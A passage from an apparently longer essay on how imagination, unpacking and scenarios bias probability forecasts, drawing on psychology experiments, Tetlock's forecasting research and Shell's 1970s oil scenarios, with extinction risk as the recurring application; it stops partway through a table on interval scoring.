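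People aged 18 to 30 put their own chance of dying if infected with Covid at 8% on average, when it was about 0.01%. People over 68 said 3.6%, when theirs was about 4.7%. Bordalo and colleagues think older people had survived many other troubles, and that memories of these competed with thoughts of Covid. People who had been through hardships unrelated to health, such as poverty or military service, did give lower estimates of the death rate. But people who had survived Covid gave higher ones, as the model predicts if having the illness makes a death from it easier to picture.

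Some other difference between people could explain these survey patterns, so in May 2023 the team ran an experiment with 3,000 people. Participants estimated the chance that a serious cyberattack would significantly affect them within five years. Before answering, one group described an experience of identity theft, another described money troubles and a third described losing a loved one to illness. The rest went straight to the estimate. Describing either identity theft or money troubles raised estimates by about 0.15 of a standard deviation. Describing a bereavement did not clearly raise estimates overall, but it did among participants who saw bereavement as relatively similar to a cyberattack.

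Bordalo and colleagues also predicted that a reminder of one experience would crowd out others. The evidence for this was weaker, and clear only among people who seemed especially reliant on experience. The reminders explain only a small part of why people disagreed about cyberattacks, but they changed people's answers even though they contained no news about cyberattacks.

There is no reliable statistic on human extinction to recall, so in this model the estimate would come entirely from experience. Forecasters with different experiences, such as living through a war, a pandemic or a software failure, might then reach different numbers from the same evidence. Asking them which cases they had in mind would reveal some of this influence.

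### What a list leaves out

Engineers often use fault trees, diagrams that divide a failure into its possible causes. *Fault Trees* (1978), by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, tested how well people notice gaps in these diagrams. Participants imagined a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many such failures belonged to each of several branches, including the battery, the fuel system, the ignition and a catch-all for "all other problems". Some participants saw a full tree, while others saw one with three main branches missing.

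People who saw the full tree put about 8% of failures in the catch-all and 39% in three branches that a second group never saw. The second group should therefore have put about 47% in its catch-all, but it put only 14% there and spread most of the missing probability among the branches it could see. A third group, whose tree left out a different set of branches, put 23% in the catch-all when it should have put 61%.

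Professional mechanics also saw a shortened tree. They noticed more of what was missing than the students did, but still gave the catch-all branch only about half the share it should have had. Drawing students' attention to whether the tree was complete helped only partly. Participants also judged a cause to be more important when the researchers drew it as two branches instead of one.

Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people judge descriptions of events, rather than the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

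P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s stands for support. Splitting an outcome into named ways it could happen, which psychologists call unpacking, usually increases its support. "A natural disaster" brings less to mind than "an earthquake, a flood, a hurricane or some other natural disaster", although both descriptions cover the same events.

In one study, Stanford students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen American death had a particular cause. Students who judged "natural causes" as a single category gave it 58% on average. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the average estimate was 32% as a single category, but the separate estimates for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%. The separate estimates for all causes of death came to 126%.

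The same thing could happen with a question about extinction. Suppose someone's support for "extinction this century" is 1 and their support for "survival" is 9. Naming pandemics, nuclear war and AI raises the support for extinction to 3, and naming several ways to avoid these dangers raises the support for survival to 18.

| What the question spells out | Support for extinction | Support for survival | Judged chance of extinction |
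|---|---|---|---|
| Neither outcome | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Ways to go extinct | 3 | 9 | 25% |
| Ways to survive | 1 | 18 | 5% |
| Both | 3 | 18 | 14% |

These invented numbers show how a person could give four answers without learning anything new about the risk. Even the last answer may be wrong. Spelling out both sides treats them more equally, but someone still chooses how finely to divide each side.

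Unpacking a category into unusual examples can lower an estimate instead of raising it, as Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004. People asked about death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" gave a lower estimate than people asked about death from disease. A list of far-fetched ways to die might therefore make extinction seem less likely, much as hard-to-picture symptoms did for Sherman and colleagues' invented illness.

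People sometimes overestimate how likely an outcome is once someone names it. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006), in *Inflation of Conditional Predictions*, showed 30 students pairs of words and asked what percentage of people, given the first word, would offer the second as their initial response. The students' average guess was 49.6%, while the true average was 9.4%. For pairs that about 4% of people produce, the guesses were around 62%. Koriat and colleagues think that seeing the second word draws attention to whatever connects it with the first, while other responses don't come to mind.

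Questions about existential risk often name the outcome, as when someone asks how likely a superintelligence is to kill everyone if a company builds one. Mentioning the deaths may draw attention to the features of superintelligence that would lead to them. To test how much this changes forecasts, a researcher could ask one group how likely extinction is if a company builds a superintelligence, and ask another group what would happen after the company builds it, without naming any outcome.

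### When detail makes a story more believable

Under the conjunction rule, several events together can't be more probable than any one of them. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice. About 85% of the undergraduates they asked thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

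They also tested 115 professional forecasters at a congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that this complete suspension would follow. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, even though an invasion of Poland was only one of the events that could lead to a suspension.

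Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. Forecasters who were asked about the suspension alone may not have thought of Poland. If so, mentioning the invasion alerted the second group to a possible cause that the first group had overlooked, and the first group's estimate may have been too low. The two groups' answers are inconsistent, but the experiment can't show which was closer to the truth.

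Gerd Gigerenzer and other critics argue that the Linda problem exaggerates how badly people reason, because "probable" can mean "plausible" or "typical" in ordinary speech. Errors become much rarer when the question asks how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. Forecasters can't count cases of extinction this way, but they can compare a prediction with a more detailed version of it and check that they gave the detailed version a lower probability.

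A detailed scenario comes true only if all its events happen, so each uncertain detail lowers its probability. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a chance of about 35%. Critics have made this point about AI 2027, a month-by-month story of AI development. But the ending could be much more likely than that one sequence, because other sequences may lead to it too.

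### Errors in both directions

A forecaster can easily make both the error shown in the fault-tree study and the one shown in the conjunction experiment, giving too little probability to the catch-all and too much to what is on the list. Correcting for omitted dangers would presumably raise the estimate, while correcting for the pull of a detailed story would lower it.

Return to the forecaster from the first section, whose list should cover 80% of the probability, with doom making up 5% of that. The listed futures should then contribute 4 percentage points to the total risk. Suppose the forecaster doubles doom's share of the list to 10% because of a vivid story, and also thinks that the list covers 95% of the probability. The listed futures now contribute 9.5 points. The effect on the total depends on how dangerous the unlisted futures are:

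| Doom as a share of unlisted futures | What the total should be | What the forecaster says |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 10.5% |
| 50% | 14% | 12% |

The same two mistakes make the forecaster too alarmed in the first case and too calm in the second, so we can't use the experiments to say whether forecasts of extinction are generally too high or too low.

### Imagining the other outcome

If imagining one outcome makes it seem more likely, imagining another might offset the effect. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this idea in *Considering the Opposite* (1984). Students who supported or opposed the death penalty read studies about whether it deters murder. Without special instructions, they found fault with the studies that contradicted their views, and those views became more extreme. Telling them to be fair and unbiased hardly helped. Telling them to ask themselves how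 they would have judged the same study if its results had pointed the other way largely removed the bias.

In 1995 Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found that explaining a second plausible outcome made people less attached to the one they had explained first, even if the second wasn't its exact opposite. Explaining an implausible outcome didn't help. In 1984 Stephen Hoch reported that when people gave reasons why a future event would and would not happen, their judgements depended more on whichever side they had considered first. A forecaster who writes a full story of doom and then adds a page about survival is therefore only weakly following the advice to consider alternatives.

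Some people imagine another outcome and then ignore it. Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues asked people to predict when they would finish a task and had some of them also describe how things might go badly. *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios While Predicting Task Completion Times* (2000) reports that the pessimistic stories had almost no effect on the predictions. Koriat and colleagues also found that exercises meant to make their students consider other responses did little to reduce the students' inflated guesses.

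Considering alternatives can even backfire. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker told people the outcome of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then asked them to list ways it might have ended differently. Listing two alternatives did not make the real outcome seem more inevitable, but listing ten did, probably because people found it hard to think of ten and took the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many. The experiment was about the past, but Sherman and colleagues had seen a similar effect with an illness that people might catch in future.

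These results favour asking each forecaster for two or three serious alternatives rather than a long list. If a long list is needed, several people could each contribute a few items, so that nobody treats their own tiredness as evidence about the outcomes. The procedure should also let the alternatives affect the final estimate, for instance by having the forecaster give each one a probability before seeing the total.

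Combining imagination with facts may also help. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes work by Alyssa Sinclair and colleagues, who had people imagine a situation involving Covid, estimate the local risk of infection, and then learn the real figure. This brought participants' sense of the risk closer to the facts, and the imagination exercise made surprising figures more effective at changing their minds. Nobody knows the real risk of extinction, so forecasters can use this method only for smaller questions within a forecast, such as how often laboratories have accidents.

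### From students to extinction

The experiments on imagination partly support Bostrom's suspicion of a good-story bias, since they show that picturing an event can make it seem more likely. They don't show that years of watching films have the same effect, or that the effect would persist when a forecaster tries to think carefully.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this kind of research more widely in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008), a chapter in a book that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky used the availability heuristic to explain why people might neglect extinction. People who have lived through small floods tend to judge from them how bad floods can get, and nobody remembers an extinction. He used the conjunction error to warn against detailed predictions of the future, because added details can make a prediction more persuasive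 even though they make it less probable.

He also warned readers against using psychology as a weapon. Someone who knows many biases can always find one to explain away an opponent's argument without checking whether the argument is correct. A critic can use these experiments to attribute a high forecast to vivid imagination and a low one to a failure of imagination, but neither charge is evidence about the risks from viruses or software.

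Most of these experiments used students, who often had little reason to care about the questions. Experts know more and usually have longer to think. Garcia Jimenez and colleagues' results suggest that solid knowledge can protect people from the effects of repetition. The mechanics noticed missing branches somewhat better than the students did, but their knowledge did not fully protect them, even on the kind of problem they knew best. The professional forecasters in Istanbul were misled by a scenario that included an invasion of Poland, and political experts have also made errors when judging unpacked outcomes.

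It seems reasonable, then, to expect the same kinds of error from experts on existential risk, who get far less feedback than a mechanic gets from a car. But the experiments don't show how large those errors would be. We can't use a half-point rise in students' ratings of an imagined meeting to decide whether to take two percentage points or ten off an expert's forecast of extinction. The experiments are more useful for testing a forecast than for correcting it. A second group of experts could answer the same question with different outcomes spelled out. If their answers were very different from the first group's, readers would know that much of the original number came from the wording.

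## Tetlock's two field tests of scenario thinking

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has twice tested whether scenario thinking improves forecasts of real political events. In the first test, specialists who worked through scenarios gave probabilities that could not all be right, and their forecasts became less accurate. In the second, volunteers with 45 minutes of scenario training made better forecasts than volunteers with no training.

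### Scenarios for Canada and Japan

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting experts' forecasts and checking them against events. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping its position or gaining strength at the next election. On average, the experts did barely better than if they had given each outcome a one-in-three chance, and worse than if they had simply predicted that the recent past would continue.

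An expert's way of thinking mattered more than their field or years of experience. Tetlock borrowed the labels "hedgehog" and "fox" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most things with one big idea, while foxes combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes made more accurate forecasts and were more willing to change their minds. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that when events surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount probability theory required, and hedgehogs by only 19%.

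If open-mindedness helps, making people more open-minded might help more. Consultants sell scenario exercises to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. Tetlock tried these exercises on his experts with two topics, the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy.

In the Canadian exercise, the experts first gave probabilities for the basic outcomes. They then gave probabilities for a much larger set of branching scenarios, which combined election results for the separatist party, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony. Only one outcome could happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 1. They did at first, but after the branching they added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among foxes.

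Support theory predicts this kind of inflation when people unpack an outcome into parts. Tetlock's explanation, which the economist Bryan Caplan reproduced on Econlib (2006), describes an expert who imagines that Quebec secedes, then that the Maritime provinces stay close to Ontario, then that Alberta explores closer ties with the United States. Each step is vivid and plausible, and "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

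The foxes who specialised in the topic inflated their probabilities the most. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss scenarios that didn't fit their theories, which protected them here but made them worse forecasters elsewhere. The foxes probably treated each scenario somewhat like a surprising event, as a reason to revise their beliefs, even though an imagined scenario is not new evidence. LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, adds that the effect was larger for experts than for people outside their field, and larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same. Experts may find it easier to supply the details that make a story convincing.

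### Rescaling the probabilities

The usual repair is to divide each probability by the total:

rescaled pᵢ = pᵢ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of all the exclusive outcomes. Suppose an expert on Canada gives these invented estimates before and after a scenario exercise:

| Outcome | Before | After | After, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays whole | 75% | 70% | 44% |
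| Quebec leaves and the rest stays together | 20% | 55% | 35% |
| Quebec leaves and the rest breaks up | 5% | 33% | 21% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

The rescaled probabilities add up to 100%, but the chance of a break-up has risen from 25% to 56%. Rescaling reduces every estimate by the same proportion, regardless of how much a vivid story has inflated each one. It would have restored the original estimates only if the exercise had inflated them all by the same factor.

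When Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency, hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the ones they had made during the exercise. After the adjustment, the foxes' accuracy had fallen to the hedgehogs' level.

Probabilities that add up to 158% are wrong whatever happens to Canada, but whether the scenario exercise makes a forecast less accurate depends on events. One version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all the outcomes and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. Quebec's separatists narrowly lost a referendum in 1995 and Canada stayed whole, so the invented expert's score would have worsened from about 0.11 to 0.48. If Quebec had left and the rest of Canada had stayed together, the exercise would have improved the score from about 1.21 to 0.66.

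Two topics are too few to show that scenario exercises usually make forecasts less accurate, and LeCompte calls the evidence on this limited. But Tetlock's experts generally overestimated the probability of change even without an exercise. For forecasters who already do this, an exercise that makes change seem more likely will probably do more harm than good.

Scenarios did help with another problem, people's tendency to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were. Going back over the conditions at the time brought the experts' memories closer to what they had predicted. But when they imagined alternative histories in detail, their probabilities again added up to far more than 100%, especially among foxes.

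### Training 1,593 volunteers

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began a forecasting tournament between five university teams. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, ran experiments on its own forecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the results.

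The volunteers needed at least a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. The researchers randomly assigned 1,593 of them to nine groups. A third received no training, a third received scenario training and a third received probability training. Within each third, some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts, and some worked in teams of up to 25.

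Both kinds of training took about 45 minutes. In scenario training, people learned to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees, which show how one event could lead to several others. Those given probability training learned to look for reference classes, average several estimates and avoid mistakes such as being overconfident or neglecting base rates.

The first year's scores covered 85 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Forecasters could choose which questions to answer, so Mellers and colleagues compared each score with other people's scores on the same question. Forecasters with scenario training scored better than those with no training (t = 3.25), and forecasters with probability training scored better than those with scenario training (t = 2.23, p = .026). The t value is the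 gap between two groups divided by its standard error, which measures how much such gaps vary by chance. If the two kinds of training worked equally well, a gap at least as large as the second one would appear about 2.6% of the time (the p value).

The raw Brier scores, on the scale from 0 to 2, show when the training helped. They cover questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| First-year forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
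|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, scenario training | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Saw others' forecasts, no training | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Saw others' forecasts, scenario training | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Saw others' forecasts, probability training | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| In teams, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
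| In teams, scenario training | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| In teams, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Scenario training helped most in the first week, when forecasters had the least information. By the middle of a question's life, its advantage had almost disappeared. In the last week, scenario-trained teams did slightly worse than untrained teams, scoring 0.24 against 0.22. This small reversal could easily be chance, since it is one of nine comparisons in the table between scenario training and no training. Still, probability training scored at least as well as scenario training in every column, and its advantage over no training lasted longer.

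Another analysis of the same year makes the ranking less certain. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, looked only at the 384 people who had attempted more than 30 questions. They found that scenario training improved Brier scores by 11% and probability training by 10%, with no reliable difference between the two. It therefore seems more certain that either kind of training is better than none than that one kind is better than the other.

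Mellers and colleagues dropped scenario training in the second year and randomly reassigned the people who had taken it to probability training or no training. Chang and colleagues instead write that the second year combined scenario and probability training in a single module. On either account, nobody tested scenario training by itself in the second year, so the tournament never repeated the first-year result.

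### Why the results differ

The 2011 training warned people not to overpredict change, write incoherent scenarios, or give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 1, all mistakes that Tetlock had seen in the Canadian exercise. It also taught them to question their assumptions, identify the main causes, and consider the best and worst cases. The trial therefore tested imagination and discipline together. The warnings could account for all of the improvement, and the scenarios might even have reduced it.

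The tasks were different too. Tetlock's experts had to assign a probability to each of many branches. The volunteers learned a method and could use it as much or as little as they liked, on questions that mostly had two outcomes. Entering a 30% chance that Berlusconi will leave office automatically gives a 70% chance that he will stay, so the format prevented most totals from exceeding 100%. The volunteers also saw their Brier scores, which would have taught some of them to stop overpredicting dramatic events.

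Researchers could test what imagination contributes by giving one group exercises in generating futures, a second only the rules for coherent probabilities, a third both, and a fourth neither. Neither of Tetlock's tests made this comparison, so they are still compatible with the view that scenarios help people notice possibilities but worsen the probabilities they assign.

Tetlock still sees value in scenarios. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) proposed combining them with forecasting, so that people first imagine several plausible futures and then judge how likely each one is. The Canadian results suggest, however, that judging likelihood needs its own safeguards.

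### Four years of training

The Good Judgment Project kept revising its training, which never took more than an hour. By the third year it also covered political leaders, institutions, other people's perspectives and wildcards, meaning accidents and other events that few people expect. Chang and colleagues put the gain over untrained forecasters at 6 to 11%, although their figure for the second year is 12%. The gains in the third and fourth years were 6% and 7%.

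These gains are useful but modest. In the first year, the average score improved from 0.42 without training to 0.38 with it. On questions with two outcomes, a forecaster who always gave 54% to the outcome that later happened would score 0.42, and one who always gave it 56% would score 0.38.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of the ten principles they had used to justify a forecast. Forecasts that relied on comparison classes (reference classes) tended to be more accurate. Forecasts that mentioned wildcards were not reliably more or less accurate, and those that mentioned other perspectives tended to be less accurate.

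Imagining wildcards may still be useful. People chose which principles to cite, and perhaps they cited comparison classes on easy questions. Post-mortem analysis had the worst scores, probably because people conduct post-mortems after a forecast has gone wrong. Wildcards are also rare by definition, so considering them might help a forecaster only occasionally, and 400 explanations may be too few to show the benefit.

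### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Tetlock had also collected much longer-range forecasts. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. The forecasters judged whether particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation.

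Specialists averaged a Brier score of 0.034 on nuclear weapons, compared with 0.057 for the others. These scores use a 0-to-1 scale, so they can't be compared directly with the tournament's. On borders, the specialists had no advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092. Both groups still did better than a formula that gave every case the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. Errors grew with time on both topics, but about two and a half times as fast for borders.

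Forecasters overestimated the probability of nuclear proliferation. Specialists exaggerated the danger less than others did, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected them to exaggerate it more, since doing so makes their work seem important. The average forecasts for border changes were too low, most clearly over the first five years. A warning against overpredicting change would probably have improved the proliferation forecasts but made the border forecasts worse.

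This is some evidence that people can forecast slow political changes decades ahead, but it comes from very few people. Only four of the 1988 forecasters counted as specialists. They answered quickly, in steps of ten percentage points, and were told to round anything closer to zero than to 10% down to zero. As a result, 65% of judgements were zero. A forecaster who put an existential risk at 3% would have had to answer zero.

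Tetlock and colleagues also asked how the scores would have changed if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have grown if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. A forecaster's record reflects only the history that happened, so a single catastrophe can reverse a ranking based on dozens of less dramatic outcomes.

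### From a hundred days to a century

Questions in the first two years of the tournament stayed open for an average of 102 days. To compare a short period with a long one, Tetlock and colleagues use the formula

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

where f is the probability of the event in one period, T is the number of periods and P is the probability that it happens at least once. The formula assumes that the risk stays constant and that the periods are independent. With a 1% risk each year, the risk over a century is about 63%. Someone who simply adds the yearly risks will say 100%, and someone who averages them will say 1%.

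The formula also works in reverse. A steady 10% risk of extinction per century implies a risk of about 0.03% in any 102-day period, and a steady 1% risk implies about 0.003%. After 102 days without an extinction, a forecaster who held either view would have an almost perfect Brier score, so we can't use short-term questions about extinction itself to decide which forecaster to trust. The risk from a new technology also may not be steady.

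Short-term questions about other events can test general skills, such as finding evidence and revising estimates. The top 2% of forecasters from the first year, the project's "superforecasters", did even better in the second, so their success was not just luck. But they were answering the same kind of question and had regular scores to learn from. They also made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Estimates of risk over a century are more like first-week forecasts than last-week ones, and even superforecasters were less accurate in the first week, when they scored 0.25, than in the last, when they scored 0.07. People can update a century-long forecast too, but they may never get close enough to the event for the answer to become obvious.

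Short-term questions also tend to have base rates, which forecasters of human extinction lack. One question in 2011 was whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coastguard officer to death with broken glass. The original 20% covered the stabbing even if nobody had imagined it, because a base rate counts events regardless of how they happen.

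The same rules of coherence apply to forecasts over a hundred days and a hundred years. The probabilities of mutually exclusive futures, including the catch-all, must add up to 1, and the risk of extinction by 2100 can't be lower than the risk by 2050. Anyone can check a forecast against these rules as soon as it appears, but its accuracy takes longer to assess. In 1997, Tetlock also asked his forecasters how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 100 years. Unless someone does so sooner, the answer won't be known until 2097.

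## Shell's oil scenarios and the evidence on scenario planning

Scenario planners describe several contrasting futures and prepare for each, without predicting which will happen. They usually give no probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score for their work. The method owes much of its reputation to the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, whose planners warned managers of an oil crisis about a year before the embargo of October 1973. Most of what people know about this success comes from the planners themselves.

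### From nuclear war to oil

Herman Kahn was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that grew out of American military planning. He became notorious for describing how a thermonuclear war might be fought and survived. In 1961 he left to found the Hudson Institute, which sold similar methods to businesses. Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener used scenarios to draw attention to causes and decision points. Fosbrook (2017) recounts in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* that many corporate planners had come to distrust forecasts that only extended recent trends, and that Kahn offered them stories as a supplement to calculation.

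Shell was an early client. Turnbull (2022) reports in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* that Pierre Wack of Shell's French company met Kahn in California in 1965. Wack had also spent five weeks with a guru in West Bengal, where he believed he had learned to see reality directly. In 1971 he joined Ted Newland, a former air force pilot, in Shell's planning department in London.

Shell was then planning six years ahead with a system that assumed existing trends would continue. But an internal study looking ahead to the year 2000 had concluded that oil consumption couldn't keep growing at its current rate, and that power would pass from the buyers of oil to the sellers.

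### How the planners built the scenarios

Wack (1985) described the exercise step by step in *Scenarios*. His first attempt, in France, used two drivers, meaning uncertain factors that distinguish one future from another. Natural gas might be plentiful or scarce, and France might or might not open up its oil market, which gave four combinations. Many planners still use this method, but Wack found that it led only to obvious and conflicting recommendations.

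Shell's first company-wide set of scenarios, in 1971, had the same problem. One scenario continued existing trends. In the others, oil-producing governments tripled their tax take, economic growth halved, or coal and nuclear power replaced some oil use. Each scenario was internally consistent, but managers did not know how to use them.

Wack's team then tried to separate what was uncertain from what was already settled. He explained that if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, anyone can predict a flood downstream within days. The planners looked for similar facts about oil. American production had peaked, Japan's demand was growing by about 20% a year, and the world would soon have almost no spare capacity.

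The planners also asked what each producing country would want. Saudi Arabia had huge reserves but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground. Iran needed money but would start to run down its reserves, so it would probably want higher prices rather than higher output. They concluded that no country had both the oil to meet the expected demand and a motive to pump it.

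In September 1972, Shell's planners presented two families of scenarios to the company's top management. In the A family, oil supply was disrupted around 1975, when producers were due to renegotiate a price agreement. Its three versions differed in whether markets, governments or nobody solved the problem. The B family assumed that there would somehow be enough oil.

The B family was meant partly to test whether the managers' own expectations were plausible. One version needed ten years of low growth, which voters were unlikely to accept. Another needed three "miracles". Explorers had to find very large reserves in every oil province at once, producers had to sell as much as customers wanted, and there had to be no disruption, such as a war in the Middle East, because there was no spare capacity. Shell's own exploration staff gave each province about a 30% chance of yielding enough. If there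 were four provinces and their chances were independent, the first miracle alone would have a probability of 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. The conjunction rule was useful here because nobody had noticed the unlikely details in a comfortable story.

The main operating companies then tested their strategies against two of the A scenarios, with a more optimistic B scenario as a check. Managers enjoyed the presentations, but Wack admits that no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres acted on them.

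For the 1973 version, the planners dropped the B family and treated the disruption as certain. They kept two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. They told refiners to expect slow growth and the exploration side to expect to lose most of its concessions.

### What Shell had and had not foreseen

The planners were right that producers would gain the power to restrict supply and would use it. They expected this to happen in 1975, during a negotiation over prices, but it happened about two years earlier, during a war between Israel and its neighbours. Still, they had noticed that without spare capacity any war in the region could cause a crisis, and that diagnosis was more useful to them than the 1975 storyline.

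They also underestimated the price. Jefferson (2022) went back to the original documents for *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*. In January 1971, Shell's planners apparently couldn't imagine oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. By January 1973, their most extreme scenario, "Energy Crisis", had it reaching $6.15. A year later, the official price of the main Saudi crude was $11.65. The highest price the planners considered had more than doubled in two years, but it was still only about half the actual price.

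Shell also acted on a scenario that didn't come true. One of the 1971 scenarios had coal and nuclear power growing quickly, and Shell's head of planning later said that this work led directly to investments in both. In 1973 Shell bought half of a company that was developing a new kind of nuclear reactor. It sold its share in 1981, after deciding that nobody could build the reactor profitably. People who tell the story of Shell and the oil embargo seldom mention the reactor investment, though it came out of the same scenario exercise.

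The planners were also slow to consider climate change. The historian Jenny Andersson went through the scenario archives for *Ghost in a Shell* (2021) and found almost no mention of the environmental effects of burning fossil fuels before the late 1980s. Jefferson dates Shell's first study of the greenhouse effect to April 1986. By then the team, celebrated for thinking the unthinkable, had been working on the future of oil for more than a decade.

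### Who tells the story

Wack was describing his own work twelve years later, when he had a consulting practice. Shell (2013) went further in a brochure marking forty years of scenarios, claiming that its decision makers were mentally prepared for the worst "because they had already imagined it". This is hard to reconcile with Wack's estimate that two-thirds of the decision centres hadn't acted. Andersson adds that economic historians paid by Shell wrote the official company history, which helped turn the scenarios into a brand.

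Even the dates are uncertain. Wack says the famous image of a canoe approaching "the rapids" belonged to the 1973 scenarios, while Jefferson says a colleague coined the term for a report of October 1974, a year after the embargo. Jefferson's memory also needs checking, because he recalls that the planners of 1974 were mindful of *Our Common Future*, a United Nations report published in 1987.

Fosbrook has questioned whether the scenarios affected Shell's operations at all. Turnbull, who used Wack's papers and British government archives, thinks they influenced both the company and the British government, but he notes that other oil companies also warned governments about shortages. Shell wanted governments to save energy rather than nationalise oil, so its planners chose which futures to present partly to persuade them.

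The exercise probably helped some managers see a real danger earlier than they otherwise would have. We can't say how much, because Shell is one company in one crisis, and nobody knows what it would have done without scenarios.

### Experiments on confidence, decisions and accuracy

Researchers have tried to fill this gap by comparing people's judgements with and without scenarios. In 1993, Paul Schoemaker, who had worked with Shell's planners, reported experiments with business students. He asked them for confidence ranges, such as two prices they were 90% sure the true price would fall between. Working with scenarios tended to widen these ranges. This is usually an improvement, because people's ranges are normally so narrow that they miss the true figure far more often than they should.

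In 1996 Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek distinguished the width of the ranges people forecast from how confident they felt. Some participants read one scenario before making a forecast and others read several conflicting ones. Conflicting scenarios led people to give wider ranges, but reading scenarios also made people feel more confident in their forecasts. Someone can therefore admit that more outcomes are possible while trusting their own judgement more. A planner who only asks participants how confident they feel would miss the change in their ranges.

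Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) had management students work on a business case to compare how scenario planning and conventional strategy tools affect decisions. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when someone describes the same options as gains rather than losses. Meissner and Wulf also reported better decision quality. But a classroom case has no later outcome, so the experiment can't show whether the decisions would have turned out well.

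Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) worked with experts instead of students. In workshops on long-range freight planning, transport specialists judged possible investments before and after considering scenarios. Their confidence didn't reliably fall, but they changed their judgements according to how useful an investment would be in the scenario they had just considered. This is a reason for caution, because a workshop organiser who chooses the scenario can influence the decision without presenting any new evidence. Experts who had worked through several scenarios tended to prefer more flexible investments, which is a sensible response to uncertainty.

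None of these four studies checked forecasts against later events. The trial of scenario training in Tetlock's tournament did, and found an improvement, but the training also included warnings about incoherent probabilities. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) calls the evidence that scenario planning counters bias "mixed", citing a 2023 review of earlier reviews.

Wider ranges also don't guarantee accuracy. Statisticians score a range by its width plus a penalty for missing:

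score = (u − l) + (2/α) × d

Here l and u are the bottom and top of the range, α is the chance the forecaster allows for a miss, and d is how far outside the range the truth falls. Lower scores are better. For a 90% range α is 0.1, so each dollar of error costs 20 points. Shell's planners never offered their highest prices as the tops of 90% ranges, but treating them that way shows what is at stake:

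| Range for the oil price | Score if the price is $2.50 | Score if the price is $11.65 |
|---|---|---|
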